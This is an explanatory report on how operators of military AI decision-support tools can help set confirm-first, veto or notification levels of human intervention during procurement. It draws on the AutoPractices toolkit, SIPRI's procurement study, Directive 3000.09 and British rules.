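# How operators help set the level of human intervention when armed forces buy AI

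## Human intervention, decision support and the procurement cycle

A military decision support system is software that sorts data, recognises patterns or recommends actions, while a person makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead, so one system can pick out tanks in a drone's video feed and another can rank courses of action for a commander.

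The level of human intervention is how much a person must or can do before an AI system's output takes effect, and at which points. There may be several points at which a person can stop, think and overrule the output, or there may be none. People mostly settle this level, knowingly or not, before the system enters service, because it depends on how engineers build the software, including whether there is a confirm button, how long an alert stays open and what the screen shows beside a recommendation. One recommendation is to consult the system's future operators while the purchase is still under way. The system should relieve them of some mental work and still leave them able to take responsibility for their decisions, though these aims can conflict.

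### Deciding and merely approving

International debate on military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without human intervention. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel in The Hague at which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished these weapons from decision support systems. She explained that the software in an autonomous weapon can link data processing to the use of force, whatever role a person has, while a decision support system needs a person to act on its output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compared the two and found that both raise problems of oversight, legal compliance and accountability. It also found issues specific to decision support that the talks on autonomous weapons had neglected.

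Although a person stands between the software and the effect, that person may have little influence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. It also reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Cooper's two statements are compatible, but he does not say in either how long the person making the final decision has to think about it, which can be no more than seconds if the whole process takes seconds.

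Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it is wrong to presume these systems preserve human judgement merely because they influence the use of force and do not execute it. People under time pressure, they say, can hardly verify the recommendations independently. On the panel that Woodcock summarised, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the human could become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether the user has time to deliberate and the information needed for a legal judgement. Detecting the shape of a tank does not establish whether attacking that tank at that moment would be lawful.

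Wood and colleagues list framing effects and automation bias among the objections to decision support. Framing effects arise when the way a system presents a choice may weaken careful judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. A report from the ICRC adds that uncertainties and biases in the tool, the user and their interaction affect one another, which makes it hard to fix one alone. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for the result. Human agency here means the capacity to understand a system, deliberate in time and act in ways that affect its use, so a person can have the formal power to decide but rather little agency.

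How much the worry applies to a decision-support system depends on which part of the work the software has taken over, and how completely. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, told the same panel that when software only detects objects in satellite images, the people who later receive the results can catch its errors. When software selects actions, far less human checking follows.

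### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for describing levels of human intervention. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a drone system might gather and analyse imagery with almost no human help but leave the choice of what to do entirely to a person.

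They rate the degree of automation on a ten-point scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank. At point 1 the computer offers no help. At point 2 it offers a full set of options, at point 3 a short list, and at point 4 a single suggestion. At point 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at point 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At point 7 it acts and then informs the person. Above that it tells the person less and less, until at point 10 it ignores the person altogether.

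Most of the argument over human intervention concerns points 5 and 6. Under a confirm-first arrangement, which the literature calls management by consent, nothing goes forward until a person approves it. Under a veto arrangement, or management by exception, the output takes effect unless a person stops it in time. Overriding is a broader term that covers rejecting, changing or stopping a system's output, or switching the system off. An operator may be able to override under either arrangement.

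Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation mainly by how it affects the person. Two of their criteria recur throughout the subject. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's attention and working memory. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard for civil aviation, advises against workload that is too high or too low. It also warns that users cannot stay aware of a system passively, so they need meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

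*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides limited evidence for considering automation in stages. It describes an experiment that compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Tracking error was highest under manual control, but pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The experiment shows that automating one stage and automating all of them can have different effects on the same people, though it cannot settle where the division should lie in other systems.

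The scale has its critics. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. STS Roundtable, a sociotechnical design network, objects that a single line from manual to automatic covers only cases in which more automation must mean less human control. It also cites Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". These objections count against using a level to predict performance, but a buyer can still use the scale to specify what the software must wait for, and for how long.

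### An invented example

Suppose an army wants a tool that searches drone imagery for objects such as vehicles and launchers, and proposes 120 an hour to two operators. An object that "goes forward" reaches an officer who considers it as a possible target. The tool and its numbers are invented. The army can choose among four levels of human intervention.

| Level | What happens to a proposed object | Arrangement | Nearest point on the ten-point scale |
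|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool ranks it; an operator decides whether to take it up | Ranking only | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | It waits until an operator confirms it | Confirm-first | 5 |
| 3 | It goes forward unless an operator stops it within 60 seconds | Veto | 6 |
| 4 | It goes forward and the tool informs the operator | Notification | 7 |

All four levels are decision support, since the receiving officer still has to act. They differ in what happens when both operators are too busy to respond: every object goes forward at levels 3 and 4, and none does at levels 1 and 2. At level 2 the operators must answer on every object, and none goes forward without their explicit approval, whereas at level 1 they can ignore the bottom of the list. The approval requirement makes level 2 look more cautious than level 1, but whether having to answer on every object makes operators think more or only click more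 is an empirical question.

The table also doesn't show that the tool gathers and analyses the imagery in the same way at every level, and that the operators can only stop what it has proposed. If the tool fails to propose an object, that object never enters the queue, and the operators cannot add it by pressing the confirm button.

### Three senses of responsibility

The hope that operators can "take responsibility" conflates three kinds of responsibility, and an operator can easily have one without the others. Causal responsibility concerns what her act or omission contributed to an outcome, and whether things would have gone differently had she acted otherwise. Felt responsibility is her own sense that she must answer for the outcome. Legal or moral answerability means that others, such as a court, a superior or the people harmed, may rightly demand that she answer for it.

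Suppose the invented tool, at level 3, labels a farm lorry as a launcher, and the 60 seconds run out while the operator is examining another object. Her failure to use her veto is one cause of the outcome, along with the tool's mistake and someone's decision to set the limit at 60 seconds. These remain the causes whether she feels responsible or feels that the machine did it. An inquiry might still name her as the person in charge, because the procedure gave her a veto.

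The FAA standard keeps the user in command partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. This is a sensible rule for designers, since someone who will have to answer for an outcome should have the means to affect it. But being answerable under the rules doesn't show that a person had those means. When a buyer adds an approval step, the only effect may be to make it clearer who is to blame.

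### The six phases of procurement

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide a typical military purchase into six phases. They argue that buyers and suppliers often make design decisions about oversight mechanisms and human–machine interaction during the purchase itself. Drawing on documents, a closed workshop and interviews, they found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI when speeding up purchasing. The phases are therefore better read as a list of opportunities to make these decisions than as a record of what buyers do. Goussac and Boulanin explain what is at stake in the specification and the contract; readers can infer the stakes in the other phases from what the parties settle in each.

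The purchase begins with an assessment of operational requirements, in which commanders describe what they cannot do now. Nearly everything is still open, including whether to buy AI at all, and Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask at this point whether some other approach would achieve the same aim. If commanders word the need as "more objects per hour from two operators", they make levels 3 and 4 attractive before anyone has discussed intervention, which a request for fewer false reports would not do.

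Procurement officials then turn the need into a specification of technical requirements, which are testable statements of what the supplier must deliver. "Operators shall retain appropriate control" is hard to test, whereas officials can easily test "One action by an operator halts every pending object" or a demand that the army can change the 60-second limit itself. This is probably the easiest stage at which to fix the level of human intervention, or to insist on several levels, since Goussac and Boulanin warn that principles officials neglect here may be difficult to retrofit. Operators can help define what information the system must provide, a task for which the FAA standard describes users' input as essential.

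In the third phase, officials explore suppliers' options and invite tenders. They may discover that no product on the market offers level 2, or that one offers a better way to pause the queue than anyone had thought to request, and they can still amend the specification. Goussac and Boulanin see a risk, however, that close collaboration lets industry shape military requirements. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace shortens this phase by letting military units buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The operators' own unit can choose the product, but if it is already finished, the supplier has decided where a person can intervene.

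Evaluation, negotiation and selection follow. Testers can put competing products in front of operators and watch how the operators handle 120 proposals an hour. If officials score the bids on detection rates alone, a product with a poor veto screen may win. The buyer also needs its own capacity to check suppliers' claims, or access to independent evaluators, as Goussac and Boulanin stress. The FAA's civil-aviation standard requires tests with representative users in a realistic environment before a system goes into use, to make sure that workload has not risen. By this stage the buyer has to negotiate any change in the level of intervention, and the supplier may ask for money or time.

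The fifth phase is contract and delivery management, in which the parties settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states bound by it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers may disagree about whether this covers a tool that only proposes objects, but the contract can at least oblige the supplier to hand over the documents such a review needs and to support new assessments as the software changes. Suppliers of AI may keep updating their software, and an update can change which objects the tool proposes, and therefore the work of the two operators, even if the confirm button stays the same.

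The last phase is review, when the system is in service and the operators know it better than the people who bought it. Commanders can still make some choices at this stage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends that they set the time, place and context in which units may use a decision support system, and that they prepare forces to adapt its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. The commander of the two operators could order level 2 near a town and level 3 in open desert, if the supplier has delivered both. If it has delivered only level 3, the commander can forbid the tool near towns or accept the 60 seconds. Goussac and Boulanin point out that for AI the six phases often run concurrently and repeat. An operator's complaint that 60 seconds is too short may therefore still become a requirement for the next version.

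## What practitioners recommend in workshops, interviews and surveys

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a toolkit from the Center for War Studies, recommends consulting operators during the purchase of military AI. It contains 54 practices for the people who commission, build, buy, test and use these systems. Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark prepared it for the AutoPractices project, which the European Research Council funded. The university published it in January 2026 in collaboration with SIPRI.

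In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Bode describes the problem behind the AutoPractices project. States broadly agree that people should keep control over the use of force, but not on how much control is enough. Since the 1960s, armed forces have in effect set their own answer through how they design and use their systems. In air defence, designers handed more and more of the work to software because people reacted too slowly, and operators became supervisors who often have only a couple of seconds to decide. If routine practices can lower the standard of control without anyone agreeing to it, different practices might raise it again. AutoPractices tried to collect such practices from people who know the field.

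### How the project gathered its advice

The team chose 49 people for their knowledge of AI in security and defence, or of AI more broadly. It sorted them into five groups: political-ethical, technical, legal, military and civil society. Each person filled in a survey, gave an interview or joined a workshop, and some did more than one.

The survey ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and had eight open-ended questions, all optional. One asked for the respondent's top three concerns about human agency during a system's life, and another asked for three activities that would damage that agency. The interviewers had no fixed list of questions and adapted them to each person's expertise. The team used the answers to compile the Center for War Studies' *Map of Practices* (2025), a working document arranged under eight themes. Twenty-one of the participants discussed a draft of the map at two workshops,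 one online in May 2025 and one in Odense in June. The team later sent the same 21 people a draft of the toolkit and revised it after receiving their comments.

The workshops also used a scenario in which a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles helps operators identify targets. Participants first chose whether the vehicles should select which data to send or send everything over a link so narrow that some of it arrives late. A selection reaches the operator in time to act but leaves her unable to see what was omitted, while the full data lets her check everything but may arrive too late. Participants later chose whether an operator who recognises a harmless object may teach the swarm on the spot to ignore it, or whether the change must be tested first. They also chose between a screen that showed only summaries, one that let the operator open the raw information, and one where the software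 judged when she needed the detail. Buyers face these same trade-offs, but the toolkit prints only the scenario and not what participants chose.

This is a reasonable way to collect ideas from specialists, but a much weaker way to find out what operators want. Military experts were only one of five groups, and the toolkit doesn't say how many people were in each. A military expert may also be a staff officer or a retired general who has never operated the kind of system being discussed. Most of the participants who agreed to be named have published on the subject. They include Klaudia Klonowska and Neil Davison, who spoke on the panel in The Hague, and Netta Goussac, who co-wrote the SIPRI procurement study. One of the toolkit's procurement practices cites an essay by Goussac. The toolkit and the SIPRI study agree that buyers should settle human oversight during the purchase, but because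 of these connections, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources.

There is least evidence on procurement itself. None of the eight survey questions was specifically about buying, and the scenario goes straight from research and development to testing. Someone must have suggested consulting operators during the purchase, in a free answer, an interview or a discussion, but the toolkit does not attribute the idea, so readers cannot tell how many people proposed it or whether any of them were operators.

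### What the procurement practice asks for

The whole toolkit is based on the definition of human agency given earlier, which has three elements: understanding a system well enough to foresee its effects in context, deliberating in time, and acting to affect its use. In the example of the invented tool, the operator lets a farm lorry go forward as a launcher. She was formally in charge, but she had agency in this sense only if she knew that the tool confuses the two, had time to look at the image, and had a control that stopped the object from going forward when she pressed it.

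The definition applies to everyone involved in a system's life, including developers and officials. Some participants objected that it seemed to cover only the moment of use. Yet most of their own answers dealt with the early stages, and one warned that "at the use stage, it might be too late".

Under Practice C of the procurement stage, officials should involve users in identifying the appropriate level of human intervention "from an operational perspective". The users' input should help officials understand what the system does, decide on the level, and choose mechanisms that let users deliberate and then act on their decisions. The team credited this practice with supporting the second and third elements of agency, but not the first. Asking operators where they need to intervene does not by itself teach them how the software fails, and the toolkit addresses that mostly through interface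 design, testing and training.

Under the same practice, the software should take over some of the analysing and combining of data, but users should still be "in the right mental state to process information" and reach a decision for which they feel responsible. The wording comes from an unnamed participant, and the toolkit doesn't define the right mental state or offer a way to measure it.

The two aims conflict because an analyst learns from the work that a tool saves her. If she searches an hour of drone footage herself, she knows which roads were busy, where the camera lost its view and which shapes she was unsure about. A tool that gives her a labelled object saves her the hour, but she doesn't learn these things. If it gives her 120 labelled objects, the strain of judging them replaces the strain of searching, and she has less information to judge them by.

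Other practices in the toolkit fill part of the gap. They list too much information, fatigue over a long operation, and working with several systems at once as things that can put an operator in the wrong state. Designers should filter the information without removing choices, offer more than one course of action, and avoid nudging the user towards any of them. A targeting screen could show the data points that led the software to select an object. These practices are concrete enough to write into a specification, and operators can say which of them matter in their own work.

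The toolkit gives differing advice on at least one point, which is whether an interface should adapt to its user. It recommends that designers consider adaptive interfaces that take account of the user's stress and fatigue. But in its practice on training operators, it notes that interaction is more predictable when the interface does not constantly change. A screen that simplifies itself when the operator is tired may relieve her, or it may hide footage she has learned to look for. Asking operators is a sensible first step, though it won't settle which effect is larger.

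Wanting operators to feel responsible also addresses only one of the three senses of responsibility distinguished in the previous section. An operator can feel responsible for an outcome she had no real chance of changing, and a buyer who aimed only at the feeling could produce it with a stern warning beside the confirm button. The rest of the practice guards against this reading by calling for mechanisms through which users can deliberate and act. A buyer should probably require those mechanisms and test whether operators feel responsible.

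### What operators can settle and what they cannot

Operators come fairly late in the toolkit's order of decisions. Before development begins, political and strategic decision-makers set the system's purposes and limits, decide which risks they accept, and set risk thresholds, above which stronger human intervention is required. Intervention is a matter of degree and should increase with risk. The mechanisms listed in the toolkit include cross-checking outputs against other sources, limiting the overall speed of decisions, and giving people a way to override the system or switch it off.

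Procurement officials then apply these thresholds to the products on offer, with advice from the operators, and testers examine the result. The toolkit contains no worked example of this division of labour, so the following example shows how it might work for the invented image-search tool.

| Who | Their part | With the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Political and strategic decision-makers | Accept or refuse risks and set thresholds | Near inhabited places, no object goes forward without an operator's approval |
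| Operators | Explain what they need in order to think and intervene | A careful check takes 90 seconds and requires the original footage |
| Procurement officials | Turn thresholds and advice into requirements | The supplier must deliver level 2, show the footage and let the army limit the queue |
| Testers | Find out whether the arrangement works in realistic conditions | Tired operators face a full queue that contains planted errors |

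Two operators who spend 90 seconds on each object can check 80 an hour, but the tool proposes 120, so 40 would pile up every hour. The army could add a third operator, have the tool propose fewer objects, or let the backlog wait. It could also move to level 3, where unexamined objects go forward automatically, but the threshold doesn't allow that near a town. The operators have not set the threshold, but they have shown what respecting it requires, and it is far better for the army to learn this before signing the contract.

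There is a good reason not to let operators set the threshold itself. Suppose the two operators prefer level 3 because their own troops are under fire and delay could kill those troops. That is important information about the danger of delay, but it doesn't give the operators authority to accept a higher risk on behalf of the farmer with the lorry, who was not at the meeting. How much risk to civilians an army may run is a legal and political question, and operators have no special standing to answer it, even though the answer will affect them.

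None of the toolkit's practices specifies who decides if operators call a threshold unworkable and officials insist on it. The wording implies that the officials do, since users' input "assists" them and the purchase must comply with the objectives and limits set earlier. The toolkit also proposes no threshold figures or risk scale, so an official cannot use it to determine whether level 2 is enough. The team left such details to each armed force because resources and contexts differ, which is understandable in a document for readers in every region.

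Testing is meant to catch problems that the consultation missed. The Center for War Studies recommends that testers try the intervention mechanisms under conditions close to the intended use, including unlikely cases, and check that users have the information they need to make lawful decisions. Testers should involve operators, lawyers and ethicists, commission independent audits, and not rely on the supplier's own results. One participant worried about staff who tick off legal and ethical frameworks "in support of delivery". To prevent that, testers' findings must be able to lead to a decision not to deploy the system at all.

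After delivery, commanders and operators can still slow the pace of operations, have several operators review a decision, or switch the system off, and they should tell the testers what they learn. The toolkit warns that organisations which prize speed may overlook the practices that support agency, and that without honest feedback faults may go unreported. Consultation during procurement must also depend on honest feedback, because a corporal who knows that her colonel wants the product is unlikely to be frank about its defects unless someone protects her when she speaks up.

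The toolkit also asks developers to involve users in designing the interface, partly to identify the right level of intervention. Operators should therefore have given their views before procurement officials consult them. Nadibaidze and Bode concede that this may be difficult when an armed force buys a finished product from a private company, though they still regard early involvement as key. In that case, operators are first consulted during procurement, after the supplier has made most of the design decisions. They can still compare products, ask for changes and explain how many people the work will take. They can also advise against buying, and a sensible buyer would make sure that this advice can still change the decision.

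### The case for setting the level elsewhere

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, doubts that the operator's power to overrule single decisions deserves so much attention. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that last-minute override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, one appears, and soldiers know little else. They would look at how and when it moves and how close it comes to known dangers. Santoro reasons that developers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. Otherwise, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a bad basis for deciding to kill.

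Santoro answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that novelty impairs human judgment too. A situation strange enough to defeat a system trained on extensive data will hardly be clear to a tired person with seconds to decide. Someone also has to decide how many missed threats to accept in return for fewer attacks on harmless vans, and Santoro wants that decision made in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't vary with the nerves of whoever is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, instead of questioning each decision.

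The part about advance decisions is strong and seems mostly consistent with the toolkit, which also puts risk thresholds first. Santoro's argument against override depends on his stated condition that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Operators often have more. One may have heard on the radio that a friendly patrol has borrowed a white van, or know that today is market day. An override lets operators use such independent knowledge, but it adds little if they have only the tool's own output. Santoro's argument therefore gives officials a more specific reason to consult operators during a purchase, which is to find out whether they have such knowledge.

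Santoro's alternative also has a problem, because noticing that a system is drifting requires someone to compare at least some of its outputs with the truth, which means examining individual cases. An operator who never questions a single van has little basis for suspecting the pattern. The FAA's design standard also warns that people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it. Santoro expects software to assist the monitors, but he offers no trial in which such monitors caught a failing system in time.

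Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University in Washington want humans to stay involved throughout. Their two-part essay *Losing the Loop* (2026) describes how a decision-maker becomes a supervisor without anyone ordering it. The software begins by sorting data, then ranks the options and filters what the person sees, and the faster pace leaves her less time to think. She still has the authority to decide, but she chooses from what the software has selected. As the system proves quick and consistent, she questions it less. Annett and Giordano also worry that commanders may assess an operation's results through the same data systems that recommended it, so the results could appear to confirm a mistaken recommendation.

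In the second part, Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy, the lower two of which correspond to decision support. At the "assistive" level, the software aggregates data and makes recommendations, and they ask operators to actively interpret and validate its outputs. At the "advisory" level, it ranks options and shapes courses of action, and they ask operators to question the model's assumptions. Above these levels, they call for structured points of intervention and enforced reviews because they consider passive monitoring inadequate. They recommend making the level of autonomy adjustable to mission and risk, with mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds and logs that others can audit.

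The essay's best point is that risk rises when the people around a system stop engaging, not simply because the system is more autonomous. The slowness of old procedures forced commanders to pause and reflect. If a purchase removes that slowness, the buyer has to restore the pause deliberately, for example with a checkpoint. However, the essay offers no data on whether checkpoints make people think. It also defines meaningful involvement very broadly, to include the ability to challenge or override outputs at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". Santoro's designers would also qualify under that last phrase.

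The two sides even disagree about what American policy already requires. Annett and Giordano write that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Santoro writes that the directive doesn't require human involvement in every decision to use force, only that systems be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". His reading fits the directive better, because the directive defines a class of weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. It would be odd to regulate such weapons while requiring a person in every engagement.

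In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress, rather than the military, set the minimum time for human decisions. The law would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group's reasoning is largely about incentives. The Pentagon wants AI at "wartime speed", programmes gain supporters once they are funded, and units come to depend on the systems they have. Everyone involved in a purchase may then have a reason to give up a few seconds of human time, including operators who must keep pace with an enemy. A statute would shift the burden of justification to whoever wanted to remove the human decision.

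The five-second figure has weaker support than the idea of a minimum. According to the paper, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. It cites two studies for this, a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a study of aids for telling friend from foe. An officer who must judge whether a blip on a screen is an airliner has a harder task than a driver who looks up at a motorway. The paper also states that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless, and a five-second window would seem to fall inside that range. The ten seconds may refer to the whole engagement and the five to the decision alone, but the paper does not explain how the two figures fit together. It does acknowledge that besides time, operators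 need training, a suitable interface and commanders who expect them to question the output.

The proposal concerns autonomous lethal engagement, so it would not apply to a tool that only recommends. A rule for decision support would have to limit the number of objects per person as well as set the length of the window. At level 3, the invented tool gives operators 60 seconds, twelve times the proposed minimum. But if six objects arrive together, each of the two operators has to examine three in that time, which leaves 20 seconds for each. During a busy spell, that could fall below five seconds even though every object still had a 60-second timer.

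The paper's other proposal, certification before a contract is awarded, is more useful for buyers of decision support. Suppliers would have to demonstrate robustness, human oversight and explainability, among other things. They would also deliver a document listing gaps in the training data, known failures and uses for which the system is not certified. Operators have no formal part in the scheme, but it would give them some of the understanding that the toolkit's procurement practice does not supply. They could then advise on the level of human intervention knowing where the product tends to fail.

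These proposals conflict less than their wording suggests. A legislature can set a minimum level of human intervention, and political leaders can set thresholds above it. Within those limits, operators can explain what they need, and commanders can tighten the rules for a particular mission. The proposals disagree mainly about the value of letting one person overrule a single output, and none of the three includes a way to test this.

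### What consultation can establish

Interviews and workshops are a good way to learn what operators need and why. An operator may mention that she watches two other systems at the same time, or that the footage arrives after the alert. One credible report like this is enough to show that a problem exists, and a buyer can act on it without knowing how many other operators would agree. The AutoPractices team did not need a large sample to learn that cognitive overload and honest feedback deserve attention.

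The results cannot show what share of operators would choose confirm-first over a veto, because the team picked its participants for their expertise and asked them for three concerns or three activities at a time. Measuring that share would take a survey that gives people who do the work the same concrete options. Even then, the answers might depend on what the respondents had used before, since it is hard to judge a 60-second veto without ever having had to use one.

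The team mentions a consensus among the participants in its appendix on method. Some agreement was to be expected, since the participants had supplied the practices and those who attended the workshops had also commented on the draft. But the team notes in the acknowledgements that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant.

Agreement among practitioners, however broad, would not show that the practice works. Testing it would require comparing purchases in which operators advised on the level of intervention with similar purchases in which they did not, or having operators work at the level they requested and counting the errors they caught. The AutoPractices team did neither. People can sincerely prefer an arrangement under which they perform worse, and design studies have begun to test how often that happens. Until a buyer has such results for its own system,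 it should treat the operators' preferred level as a proposal for testers to compare with at least one alternative.

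## What procurement rules ask of operators and suppliers

Officials have to consult operators only if a rule or contract requires it, because a toolkit can only make recommendations. American and British rules cover safe and responsible AI in detail, and include some provisions on what operators must be able to see and switch off. They have much less on who must ask operators for their views, and officials who have to ask may still be free to ignore the answers. The table compares five arrangements on these points.

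| Arrangement | What operators get | Phase | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (United States) | An interface they can understand, with procedures for switching functions on and off | Design and testing | Senior defence officials |
| Software acquisition pathway (United States) | Continuing involvement under a user agreement | Planning and each release | Whoever the agreement names |
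| Project Agincourt (United States) | A link to developers and manufacturers in a trial purchasing process | Still open | Still open |
| Integrated Procurement Model (United Kingdom) | Improvements in the light of experience | After the first delivery | The Ministry of Defence |
| Brave1 market (Ukraine) | A choice among products on sale | Selection | The unit that buys |

### Directive 3000.09 and its boundary

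The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the interface of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let trained operators tell which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. Operators must also be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator.

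Officials could turn these provisions into tests fairly easily. A tester of something like the invented image-search tool might ask a trained operator what will happen to the objects in her queue if she does nothing for the next minute, and fail the interface if she doesn't know.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They must repeat the review if a later version's algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ substantially from what they approved. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, do not need this review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks.

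None of these provisions requires anyone to consult operators. The interface has to work for them, but officials and engineers decide what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for a particular weapon. The directive requires realistic testing, which may show that they decided badly, but only after the system has been built.

The directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system. The invented tool only proposes objects to an officer, so it would probably fall outside the directive at all four levels of intervention. If the supplier built the same software into an armed drone, the directive would apply, because it covers autonomous functions in weapon systems. An operator could therefore press the same confirm button in both cases but have the directive's protection only when using the drone.

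*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes moving this boundary by treating the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This suits decision support, since the software that ranks and filters targets can influence an attack more than the missile does. But a broad definition could also cover maps, message systems and weather forecasts, and senior officials who had to approve all of these would soon give each one very little attention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes the more modest proposal of tightening definitions within the existing framework, because it finds that people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

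The directive may be changing. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported objections from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone who relies on the 2023 provisions should check that they still apply. An annual review could also give operators a regular opportunity to report gaps in the interface rules, if the Pentagon asks them.

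### American rules that involve users

The software acquisition pathway comes closest to what the toolkit recommends. Under the Pentagon's Instruction 5000.87, as issued in October 2020, the programme manager and the sponsor (the organisation that needs the software) make a user agreement. This commits them to involving users continuously and sets out who decides what goes into each release. At least once a year, the sponsor and the users also carry out a value assessment to judge whether the software has improved the mission enough to justify its cost.

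Suppose the army bought the invented tool this way and its operators found the 60-second veto window too short. If the user agreement gave their representative authority over priorities, she could put a longer window into the next release. No other American arrangement in the table gives operators so direct a route. But the agreement covers software in general and does not guarantee that anyone will discuss the level of human intervention. A value assessment that counted objects per hour could even favor a shorter window. An official who wants operators to help set the level should therefore include it explicitly in the agreement.

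Human factors integration, called human systems integration in the United States, is the part of procurement that fits equipment to the people who will use it. The main documents are Instruction 5000.95 in the United States and JSP 912 in the United Kingdom. These policies are useful for decision support because they cover equipment in general, not only weapons. They also cover workload, displays and training, which operators know well. Their weakness is that a programme can produce a human factors plan without changing the product much.

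A newer software instruction may make it harder for operators to influence the design. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction took effect on September 8, 2026, and directs the department to look first to existing software, open-source software and commercial products before developing or acquiring anything new. This saves time and money, but operators will more often see the software after its developers have decided where a person can intervene.

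Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on September 30, 2026, to prepare a possible command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office in charge will also prototype a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Direct contact could let an operator explain what is wrong with a veto screen to the engineer who can fix it. But the emphasis on speed may mean that the process mostly collects requests for more speed, and the outline does not specify what operators will be asked about or whether anyone must act on their answers.

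### Britain and Japan

The British directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has a broader scope than Directive 3000.09. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 text requires "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices for all defence projects that include AI. It would therefore cover an image-search tool whether or not the tool legally counted as a weapon. Each of the ministry's commands and component organisations has since nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the right processes and policies are in place. This usefully gives operators someone to complain to, but it does not give them the power to decide.

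The Integrated Procurement Model, which the ministry adopted in the same year, aims to make procurement faster. It sets maximum times of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, and makes "spiral development" the default. The ministry delivers a minimum version quickly and improves it as experience and technology advance, instead of waiting for a complete product that may arrive out of date.

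Spiral development could help operators a lot, because people find it much easier to criticise a veto they have used than one they have only read about. But if the army first fields the invented tool with level 3 only and plans to add level 2 later, operators may work for months without a confirm-first option, and the later release will have to compete for money with everything else. Goussac and Boulanin note that the model includes expert checks at the start of a programme but does not specify how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI enter the process.

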